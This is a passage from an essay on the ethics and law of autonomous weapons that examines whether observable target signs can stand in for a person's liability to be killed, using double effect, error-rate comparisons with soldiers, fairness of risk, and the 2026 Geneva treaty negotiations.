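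Sparrow concedes that this makes the case much weaker than critics would like, but he thinks it is strong enough to support a treaty banning the weapons. Skerker and colleagues object that poison gas and napalm are evil in themselves because they cause gratuitous suffering, whereas a robot's bullet need not hurt more than a soldier's. Because Sparrow's objection appeals to convention, it could also fade as people got used to the weapons. Sparrow can reply that what counts as respectful treatment of the dead also changes, but this doesn't make it acceptable to treat corpses with contempt.

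### The weapon as a tool

In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller takes the tool view further than Sparrow does. He thinks critics anthropomorphise autonomous weapons when they complain that machines decide who dies, because the weapons only carry out targeting rules that people programmed into them. When a weapon kills someone, the human who decided to kill is whoever determined which kinds of people and objects it would attack.

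This fits a simple proxy well, because anyone can read a rule like "Fire at people in enemy uniform who are shooting at our troops", and an identifiable person chose it. This fits a trained classifier less well. People still chose to deploy the classifier, but perhaps nobody can state the rule it learned.

If Heller is right, the people who choose the sign can satisfy the requirement to kill for the right reasons, for example by choosing it because it shows that someone is a threat. *A case for “killer robots”* quotes a related argument that Burri made in 2018. He argued that the machines needn't be sophisticated moral deliberators, provided that a conscientious officer deploys them only where they can identify sufficient conditions for permissible killing. A good proxy has to meet the same standard, and Burri leaves a person to judge where it does.

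Heller also doubts that many soldiers meet the standard that critics set for machines. He argues that in a firefight few of them think about what it means to take a life, because most are trying to survive. He also cites studies that found far lower rates of post-traumatic stress disorder among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat. Soldiers may still have a duty to act for the right reasons, but anyone who thinks that killing without those reasons is always impermissible must also condemn much of ordinary warfare.

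The International Committee of the Red Cross makes a version of the objection that doesn't assume the machine decides anything. It argues that someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know which target it will attack, where, or exactly when, and so doesn't intend each specific attack. Heller answers that militaries have long used weapons and tactics with the same feature. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, seeks out any submarine within range. Soldiers lay down barrage fire to fill an area, without aiming at anyone in particular.

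His examples show that people can intend to attack whatever belongs to a certain class without knowing its members. They are less useful for understanding what happens when the class includes innocent people, as it often would with a real proxy.

### Did anyone intend to kill the herder?

A commander orders a weapon to kill anyone in a valley who is holding a rifle. He wants to kill enemy fighters and has nothing against herders, but he knows that some herders carry rifles. The weapon shoots a herder. Whether the commander has broken the rule depends on the word "intentionally" in it. The designers could leave that word out of the program, but it still applies to him.

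The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers usually trace to Thomas Aquinas, sometimes permits people to cause harm that they foresee but don't intend. It usually has four conditions. The act must not be wrong in itself, the agent must intend only the good effect, the bad effect must not be the means to the good one, and the good effect must be important enough to justify the bad one. A pilot who bombs an ammunition factory, knowing that the blast will also kill a family next door, might meet all four. He would fail the third if he killed the family to demoralise the enemy, because their deaths would be his means.

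One answer is that the commander, like the first pilot, foresaw the herder's death without intending it. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe observed that an action is intentional "under a description". If a man saws a plank without knowing that it belongs to Smith, he intentionally saws a plank but doesn't intentionally saw Smith's plank. Similarly, the commander intends the death of a man with a rifle, but not under the description "the death of an innocent man". His plan would work just as well if all the herders survived, and he would gladly swap the weapon for one that spared them.

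The other answer is that the commander intended the herder's death. He ordered the weapon to kill everyone who matched, and the herder matched. The weapon aimed at this man and would have fired again if its first shot had missed, whereas nobody aims at the family beside the factory. The herder was also already innocent when the weapon fired, so his innocence isn't an effect of the shot, as a bystander's death is. His death is a single event, and it is what the order called for. Anscombe's distinction shows that the commander didn't kill the herder because he was innocent, or while knowing that he in particular was innocent, but it doesn't make the death a side effect.

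Anscombe herself distrusted this use of double effect. In *War and Murder*, she attacked the idea that people can make an act lawful by privately directing their intention. On that view, a servant could hold the ladder for his thieving master as long as he did it only to keep his job. A commander who orders an attack on everyone with a rifle but says he is aiming only at the fighters among them sounds uncomfortably like that servant.

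The second answer seems better. The commander intends the herder's death, and he can plead ignorance of the man's status. Ignorance is a good excuse for the man with the saw if he had no idea that the plank was Smith's, but the commander has some idea that the herder may be innocent. In the earlier example, 30 of the 90 people holding rifles in the valley weren't fighters. A commander who knew those figures would be ignorant only of *which* people were innocent. Attacking all 90 would be like shooting through 90 closed curtains, knowing that there was a child behind 30 of them.

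If the sign failed only once in a million times, he would have a much stronger excuse, like a careful soldier who makes an honest mistake. There is no obvious point between these two cases where a culpable policy becomes an excusable error. Every real weapon falls somewhere between them, which is awkward for anyone who regards discrimination as an absolute constraint.

If the herder's death were a side effect, the proportionality rule would govern it, and a commander could aim a weapon at a group that was one-third innocent as long as the fighters in it were valuable enough targets. But Article 51 of Additional Protocol I also prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including those that by nature strike military objectives and civilians without distinction, even if the attacker would rather miss the civilians.

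On the Red Cross's view, the user's intention doesn't extend to each attack, so it is hard to say that anyone intended to kill the herder. On Heller's view, the weapon gives effect to its operator's intentions even when it attacks a general class of targets. A defender of the tool reply who uses Heller's argument to show that a human decides on every killing can't then say that nobody decided to kill the herder, only that the person who decided didn't know who the herder was.

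### Whether intention affects what is permissible

Some philosophers think that the commander's intentions don't affect whether he may give the order. In "Self-Defense" (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot asking whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thought it would be very odd to tell him that it depends on whether he intends to destroy the factory or to kill the children. In her view, he needs to know about the town and the war rather than his own intentions.

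T. M. Scanlon developed this view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argued that people often confuse whether an act is permissible with how well the agent decided what to do. A person's intentions bear directly on how well he decided, but they usually bear on permissibility only indirectly, for example by giving evidence of what he will do next. On this view, the racist soldier would deserve severe criticism for his motives, but it wouldn't follow that any of his killings was impermissible. The argument from right reasons would then be much weaker against a weapon that was never wrong.

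If, as the same view holds, intentions don't determine what is permissible, the commander can't justify the herder's death by showing that he never intended it. He needs facts about the valley that justify firing at everyone with a rifle, including the chance that a given person carrying one is innocent. Thomson and Scanlon's view therefore helps considerably to justify a perfect proxy, but not an imperfect one.

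Their view is controversial. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her race seems to act impermissibly, and not just from a bad motive, even if he could properly have rejected her for other reasons. Scanlon allows that an act's meaning, which depends partly on the agent's reasons, can sometimes affect whether the act is permissible. So if sending a robot to kill someone expresses contempt for him, as Sparrow claims, that could make the act impermissible.

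### What combatants owe one another

Skerker and colleagues try to explain what is wrong with autonomous weapons without relying on anyone's motives. They imagine an agreement between volunteers in which each side gives up a right not to be attacked, so that enemy soldiers who fight by the rules may attack them. Without such an agreement, doing their duty would require soldiers on either side to wrong the people they shot.

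They argue that only someone who can bear duties can hold a permission of this kind. Such a person must be able to recognise moral reasons and judge when to hold back, which requires understanding what other people's lives are worth to them. They think people get this understanding from having projects of their own and knowing that they will die. A machine has neither, so soldiers can't have given it permission to attack them, and an enemy officer can't pass his own permission on to it. They compare the officer to an accountant whose client has let her see confidential papers. She may read them but may not send them to another firm for assessment.

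On this account, a soldier must have the capacity to act for moral reasons, but he need not use it. Even a soldier who kills without a thought has that capacity, so the argument doesn't depend on soldiers having good motives. If no soldier has given up his right in favour of a machine, then everyone a machine targets is an illegitimate target, and no physical sign could show otherwise. Even a weapon that always identified soldiers correctly would therefore break the moral rule whenever it targeted one.

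An anonymous referee put a dilemma to Skerker and colleagues. If a weapon is simple, a soldier is only using it to kill, and nobody has handed the task to anything. If it is sophisticated enough to keep to the rules of war, it may be a moral agent, to which soldiers could give up their right after all. Skerker and colleagues accept the point about simple weapons. For sophisticated ones, they return to the three kinds of mistake and reply that a machine might keep to the rules as well as people do because it makes fewer empirical and practical mistakes, while still lacking what moral agency requires.

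Their concession matters for proxies because a weapon that checks only for an enemy uniform and a firing machine gun follows a very simple rule, not far from that of a homing torpedo. If it counts as a tool, the gunner has already given up his right in favour of the officer who uses it, and the objection doesn't apply. But if engineers replaced the rule with an elaborate program that chose exactly the same targets, the same gunner would apparently be wronged. Skerker and colleagues could reply that using a tool really does differ from handing over a task, since the accountant may use a spreadsheet but may not pass the work to another firm. It is much less clear at what point using a weapon becomes handing over the task.

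Their account also depends on soldiers on both sides being moral equals, which McMahan denies. Their main aim is to explain why so many people find the weapons repugnant, so they don't try to convince him. They also don't say whether the wrong they describe is serious enough to rule out a weapon that would spare many civilians.

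## If the weapon kills fewer innocent people than soldiers do, is the proxy good enough?

A family living near a front line may care more about whether a weapon will kill them than about whether it kills for the right reasons. Arkin defends autonomous weapons on that basis in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. He is convinced that robots can behave better than soldiers in battle, though not perfectly, and he thinks that saving civilian lives would make them worth building. On this view, we can conclude little from a proxy's errors until we compare them with those of the soldiers the weapon would replace.

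### Soldiers use signs too

Soldiers can't sense innocence either, so their rules of engagement often replace the moral question with something they can observe. At checkpoints in occupied Iraq, for example, American soldiers fired on cars that kept coming after warning signals, because such a car might carry a bomb. Failing to stop stood in for hostile intent, and some drivers who had misunderstood the signals died along with their passengers. So relying on a proxy can't be enough to condemn an autonomous weapon.

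A soldier can depart from the rule, though. If he sees children in the front seat, he can hold his fire even though the car has passed the line. He can also shoot someone who doesn't meet the rule's criteria. Defenders of autonomous weapons think the second kind of departure is the bigger problem, because war makes people frightened, exhausted and angry.

Arkin gives six reasons to expect robots to do better. They needn't protect themselves, so they can wait when they are unsure. They may have better sensors than people, feel no anger or fear, and combine information from more sources before firing. They could also watch the soldiers beside them and report crimes. Finally, they need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to disregard whatever doesn't fit what they expect. He thinks this contributed to the American cruiser *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian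 airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's system had recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them.

Better sensors, faster processing and avoiding scenario fulfilment would all reduce sensing errors. Waiting before firing could also reduce proxy errors, because a machine has no life to lose and can use a stricter sign. It can leave a man with a rifle alone until he fires it, whereas a soldier who waited that long might die. But if an army sets its machines to fire at everyone with a rifle, they will still shoot herders who carry one.

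### The survey of American troops

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on the mental health and ethics of troops in Iraq. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture, either to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. On some questions the two services differed:

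| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they didn't know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants as those with low levels. This fits Arkin's view that emotion causes much of the abuse.

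The survey is disturbing, but none of the findings Arkin lists gives the rate at which troops shot the wrong people, which the comparison needs. "Mistreatment" meant needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone. The answers were self-reported, so they may understate the abuse, and they come from one counter-insurgency war, in which fighters hid among civilians. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam that does cover killing. It found that every man in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8% of those in light combat had seen atrocities or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. But it counts witnesses together with killers, so it doesn't give a rate of wrongful killing either.

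Some of the results also suggest cheaper remedies than robots. A third of the marines and more than a quarter of the soldiers did not agree that their officers and NCOs had made it clear that they mustn't mistreat noncombatants. Armies could make this clearer to the troops they already have.

The comparison also requires evidence of how robots would behave, which a survey of soldiers can't provide. Arkin says it is too early to tell whether his project will succeed, and he lists distinguishing combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

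### Twenty per cent against five

John Danaher illustrates the comparative defence with a soldier who picks the wrong target 20% of the time and a machine that does so 5% of the time. If each carries out 100 attacks, the soldier attacks 20 wrong people and the machine attacks five. Anyone who insists on sending the soldier has to explain to the 15 additional victims why they should die so that a human can make the decision. Vague unease about killer robots is not an adequate response to this powerful argument.

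The percentages are only an illustration, and real ones would be hard to get. According to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, armies typically use autonomous weapons only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships. So there is little field experience from which to calculate how often such a weapon picks the wrong person. Results from a test range wouldn't be enough. An earlier version of the paper, the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), warns that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures make these weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Soldiers' error rates are uncertain too, because armies often don't find out who they have killed. The two rates would also have to come from the same kind of place, since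 a sign that works at the front can fail badly in a town where most armed people are civilians.

Even accurate rates would leave out the number of attacks. The table keeps Danaher's percentages and changes only how often the machines attack.

| | Attacks | Share on the wrong person | Wrong people attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Machines | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Machines | 400 | 5% | 20 |
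| Machines | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |

The machines lose their advantage once they attack more than four times as often as the soldiers would have (0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4). A large increase is plausible, because a cheap drone doesn't tire and the side that sends it risks none of its own soldiers' lives. In the opening of the war on Iran, targeting software helped planners strike more than 1,000 targets in a day.

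Defenders can answer that the extra attacks might replace something worse, such as shelling, or end the war sooner. If so, the right comparison is between whole wars. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the defence depend on a forecast of how armies and their enemies will behave, and a low error rate can't show that the forecast is right.

### One mistake in every copy

Different soldiers make different mistakes. One panics at loud noises, another distrusts young men on motorbikes, and a third is careless after dark. Copies of the same weapon run the same software, so a situation that causes an error in one will probably cause the same error in all of them.

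Two forces with the same average error rate can therefore do very different kinds of harm. Suppose soldiers and machines each carry out 50 attacks in each of 20 villages, and each force attacks the wrong person 5% of the time, or 50 times in all. The soldiers might make two or three of these mistakes in each village. The machines might make all 50 in one village, massacring innocent farmers who carry a long-handled tool that the software classifies as a rifle.

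Shared software also has an advantage, because once engineers find the fault they can correct every copy, whereas each new group of soldiers has to learn restraint from the beginning. But somebody has to notice the fault first, and if the weapon records each dead farmer as an armed man, its logs will show 50 successes. An army could limit the damage by sending a few copies at first and investigating who they killed before sending more, though this would delay deployment in the middle of a war.

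### Can a lower risk satisfy people's rights?

So far the defence has treated innocent deaths as a total to be reduced. Someone who regards discrimination as a constraint can object that the five wrong attacks aren't permissible just because soldiers would have made 20. Simpson and Müller point out that most earlier defences of the weapons, including Arkin's, don't answer this objection. They want to show that robots may kill even if just war theory is right to assume that total welfare doesn't decide what is right.

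They start with the example of a bridge. Engineers can't build a bridge that will never fall down, so society sets a *tolerance level*, which is how reliable the bridge must be given its cost, its usefulness, the expected harm if it fails, and who would suffer it. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths are tragic but nobody is to blame, because making the bridge stronger would have taken resources needed elsewhere.

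For some products, only a large number of cases can show whether they meet the standard. If no more than one patient in 1,000 ought to suffer hallucinations from a malaria drug, one man's hallucinations don't show that the drug is unacceptable. Simpson and Müller think an autonomous weapon can likewise be permissible even if it sometimes kills the wrong person. In their view, this depends on whether it redistributes the risks of war fairly, and they argue that some weapons would. They conclude that governments have a duty to regulate how the weapons are designed and made.

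This fits sensing errors well but proxy errors less well. A weapon that shoots a herder for holding a rifle hasn't broken down, and its designers may have known that herders in the area carry rifles. Simpson and Müller could reply that the weapon's purpose is to attack combatants, so shooting a herder is a failure whatever the program specifies.

Even if the weapon kills fewer innocent people, fairness also depends on who bears the risk. In the invented valley from the beginning, 30 of the 900 civilians were herders with rifles. Suppose soldiers would kill nine of the 900 more or less at random, so that each person's risk is 1%. A weapon that targets rifles might kill only four, but all four would be herders, whose risk would rise to about 13%. Total deaths would fall by more than half, while the herders would be 13 times as likely to die. Real soldiers would also be more likely to shoot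 herders than other civilians, so the actual shift might be smaller. Someone who counts only total deaths will prefer the weapon, but a defence based on fairness also has to persuade the herders.

Don Howard, a philosopher of science, also defends the weapons in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022), stressing the moral gains they might bring. Besides lowering the number of innocent people killed, such gains can support a claim of right. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to choose means that minimise harm to civilians, so if an army is going to attack anyway, the people nearby can demand that it use the weapon least likely to kill them. Their claim is strongest when the weapon reduces the danger to everyone.

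### The soldier in the bath

An error rate counts only shots at the wrong people, so it leaves out the occasions when a soldier could lawfully have killed someone and chose not to.

In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Michael Walzer collects several cases of soldiers who were reluctant to shoot an enemy. The poet Robert Graves, sniping in the First World War, saw a German soldier taking a bath. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, had a clear shot at a man running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't fire. He wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature".

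Neither man was hors de combat. Walzer accepts that soldiers may kill an enemy who is bathing or holding up his trousers, and he doesn't think Graves and Orwell had a duty to hold their fire. On the traditional view, a weapon that killed both men would therefore comply with the principle of discrimination, and the killings would count as two successes in Danaher's comparison.

Even if the weapon kills fewer innocent people, replacing soldiers with it removes their reluctance to kill. On McMahan's account, many lawful targets are innocent because they are defending their country against an unjust attack. No rule based on uniforms can spare them, but a soldier who hesitates sometimes does. As evidence of how hard it is to turn people into fighters, Arkin cites a wartime study in which only 15% of 400 American soldiers had fired at enemy positions during an engagement, though 80% had the opportunity.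 Historians dispute the study, but if it is even roughly right, reluctance to kill saves a great many people whom the law doesn't protect.

Mercy of this kind is rare and unreliable, and often depends on whether the other man happens to look pitiful. Graves's sergeant took the rifle and shot the man in the bath. A soldier who holds back may also let an enemy live who kills someone the next day. Designers could even program a weapon to spare people who are bathing, though this exception, like others, would cover only the cases they thought of. But a soldier can also refuse to take part in a massacre. A commander who wants one needs many people to go along with it, but only a few if there are enough machines.

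Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz develop this worry in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). They point out that many of the worst atrocities were systematic, committed by people who killed calmly and followed a procedure, whereas defenders of autonomous weapons tend to picture soldiers who have lost control. They argue that autonomous weapons would worsen two familiar features of systematic killing: the people targeted become items in a category, which makes their deaths seem to matter less, and the killers lose the habit of making moral judgments about what they do.

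This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that removing emotion is enough to make killing humane. Arkin lists revenge, genocidal thinking and profit among the reasons why people kill civilians in war, and says that such thinking is alien to artificial intelligence, but people capable of it would write the target profiles. Killing can also become systematic when people approve every attack, as it did with the Israeli officers who reported spending about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. So the argument counts against some human targeting as well. It has much less force against a weapon that shoots down missiles.

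### Settings where a sign might be enough

Missile defence is the best case for a proxy. Many warships carry guns that can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without further instructions, because a person might not react in time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* points out that such systems attack objects that "can, by definition, only be hostile". The missiles also have nobody on board.

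The definition covers missiles, but the weapon tests for something like speed and direction. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. So even the best setting needs some check on what else might match the profile. Crews usually supervise these systems and can stop them.

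Submarines are nearly as good a case. Few civilians travel under water, and a submarine's sound is hard to confuse with a fishing boat's. During the Cold War the US Navy built a deep-water mine called CAPTOR, which ignored surface ships and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a submarine. But the sound may not show who owns the submarine. Russian-built Kilo-class submarines serve in the navies of China, India, Iran and Vietnam, among others, so a weapon that recognised only the class might sink a neutral country's boat. A navy can reduce that risk by choosing carefully where it uses the weapon.

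Targeting the vessel also changes how the rule applies to the people inside. The crew of an enemy submarine may include a medic, whom nobody may deliberately attack, but the navy is attacking the submarine, so his death is judged under proportionality. That difference is real if the submarine is what threatens the attacker, though it doesn't make the medic any safer.

Land areas without civilians look similar but are less reliable because people can walk into them. The usual example is the zone between North and South Korea. Wood mentions reports that sentry guns there can call out a warning and recognise several signs of surrender. Almost no innocent people cross such a border, but in 2017 a uniformed North Korean soldier ran across it to defect while his own side shot at him. A gun that fired at every uniformed person coming from the north would have shot him too. Keeping civilians out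 also doesn't protect wounded soldiers, whose uniforms still match the gun's target description.

John Canning, an engineer who worked for the US Navy, proposed a different restriction. Autonomous weapons would attack the enemy's weapons, and only humans would target people. This is like aiming at an archer's bow instead of the archer. The machine could first warn people to drop their weapons and move away, so it might disarm a force without killing anyone.

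Canning's proposal to attack weapons rather than people is a large improvement when the target is a missile launcher or an unattended gun. The sign ("this is a weapon") then describes the thing under attack, so the owner's guilt no longer matters in the same way. When someone is carrying a rifle, the proposal works only if the machine can destroy the rifle without seriously hurting him. If it fires a bullet or a grenade at the rifle on a herder's shoulder and kills him, calling his death a side effect is hardly more convincing than a commander's claim that he meant to kill only the fighters among the people with rifles. The proposal also allows the machine to destroy a rifle the herder may need, though that is a much smaller wrong than killing him.

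### A bomb or a drone

Nathan Wood thinks the restriction to such settings concedes too much. He holds that a weapon's weaknesses only limit where commanders may send it, and he tests this view on an example in which the weapon makes mistakes about people.

An enemy command centre stands in a city. Most of the people inside are soldiers, but there are usually five to ten civilians too, such as cleaners and secretaries, and a few dozen more work in the office building next door. The target is so important that, by assumption, up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. The attacker can drop a guided bomb, which will destroy the building and kill everyone in it, or send in a small armed drone that chooses its own targets. The drone recognises uniforms well and weapons less well. It will kill every soldier, but also mistake some mops for rifles and some telephones for pistols, and so kill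 three to five civilians.

Wood argues that the drone must be lawful because the bomb would be, and that the commander may even have a duty to use the drone because it is expected to kill fewer civilians. One objection is that the bomb kills the cleaners incidentally, whereas the drone aims at them. Wood replies that only people can attack anything, and that the drone merely carries out a process that the commander started and directed at a command centre. He adds that if a weapon breached the principle by failing to tell cleaners from soldiers, the bomb would be worse, since it can't tell them apart at all.

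If the bomb is the alternative, this argument is persuasive. The bomb would kill everyone in the building, so the drone puts no civilian in more danger, and some will live. The cleaners would choose the drone, so this case is much easier than that of the herders, whose risk went up. But using a small drone is less expensive than destroying a building and does less political damage. An army that has one may attack ten less important offices that it would never have bombed, and the people in those offices would have been better off without the drone.

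The example is also hard to reconcile with a limit Wood accepts. He agrees that the law would forbid a weapon that guaranteed the death of every enemy combatant, since that would amount to giving no quarter. He therefore thinks autonomous weapons arguably need some means of recognising people who are hors de combat, unless the army uses the weapons in a way that avoids the problem, such as for a single strike. A drone going from room to room makes many separate strikes. It is supposed to identify soldiers by their uniforms and kill them all, so it needs to detect when one has dropped his rifle or lost consciousness.

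The ICRC's position paper rejects the step on which Wood's argument depends, though it isn't a reply to him. It counts each instance in which an autonomous weapon selects and strikes a person or object as an attack, and each attack begins when someone switches the weapon on. On this reading, the commander has made a separate attack on each person the drone shoots, including the cleaners, rather than a single attack on a command centre. The paper requires him to make sure beforehand that every possible strike will be lawful, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active.

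Both sides agree that the weapon decides nothing and that the law binds the commander, but they disagree about what he is attacking. Wood's reading works best when the target is a place or an object that would be a lawful target anyway. It works badly for a drone searching a valley for people with rifles, because the valley has no command centre for him to attack. He would have to say that his target is the valley, and Article 51 prohibits treating an area with separate military targets scattered among civilians as a single target. That leaves the drone's selections of individual people as the only attacks.

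The Red Cross also doubts that a commander could do the checking it demands. Stealing weapons from an army base would count as direct participation in hostilities if the thief wanted to help the enemy, but not if he only wanted to sell them. Governments also disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to negotiate. The paper concludes that it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using these weapons against people wouldn't carry a significant risk of breaking the law.

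That conclusion may be too strong for very narrow signs, such as an enemy uniform on someone firing a machine gun at the attacker's troops. A commander who switched on an autonomous weapon limited to such signs for ten minutes could foresee most of what it might do. But armies want these weapons partly for longer and wider searches, where the Red Cross's demand is much harder to meet.

### What current rules say about targeting people

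The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty banning all autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly, as well as any whose effects their users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Armies could still use other autonomous weapons against objects, but only where there are no civilians and within limits on the types of target, the area and the length of the operation. The ICRC argues that these limits largely follow what armies already do, and that a ban would be most effective before weapons that target people are developed.

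The anti-personnel mine is a possible precedent for banning weapons that identify people by physical signs. "Weight greater than 10kg" is a physical profile of a person, and the 1997 Mine Ban Convention forbids its members to use weapons triggered in this way. But Russia and the United States have not joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have recently left because of the threat from Russia.

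American policy doesn't prohibit weapons that choose people as targets. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. The directive exempts certain operator-supervised systems from these reviews, such as those defending ships and bases, but only if they attack materiel. A weapon that selects people must therefore pass both reviews. The directive leaves reviewers to decide whether a given sign is good enough.

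In 2023, the United Nations Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for new rules by 2026. With the deadline approaching, they repeated the call in August 2026, warning that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", as The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported.

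Three months later, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to negotiating them, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). But the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing law already covers the weapons.

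In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), whose newsletter favours a treaty, reports that by about two in the morning on the last night, a plan for a binding protocol had become a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

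The conference ended on 21 November by giving an expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft the instrument. Its members will decide only afterwards whether the instrument will be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the meeting called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, JURIST reports. The final wording doesn't commit anyone to banning weapons that target people or to restricting the signs such weapons may use. For now, states that want to build such weapons are bound by the general law of war and whatever policies they set for themselves.
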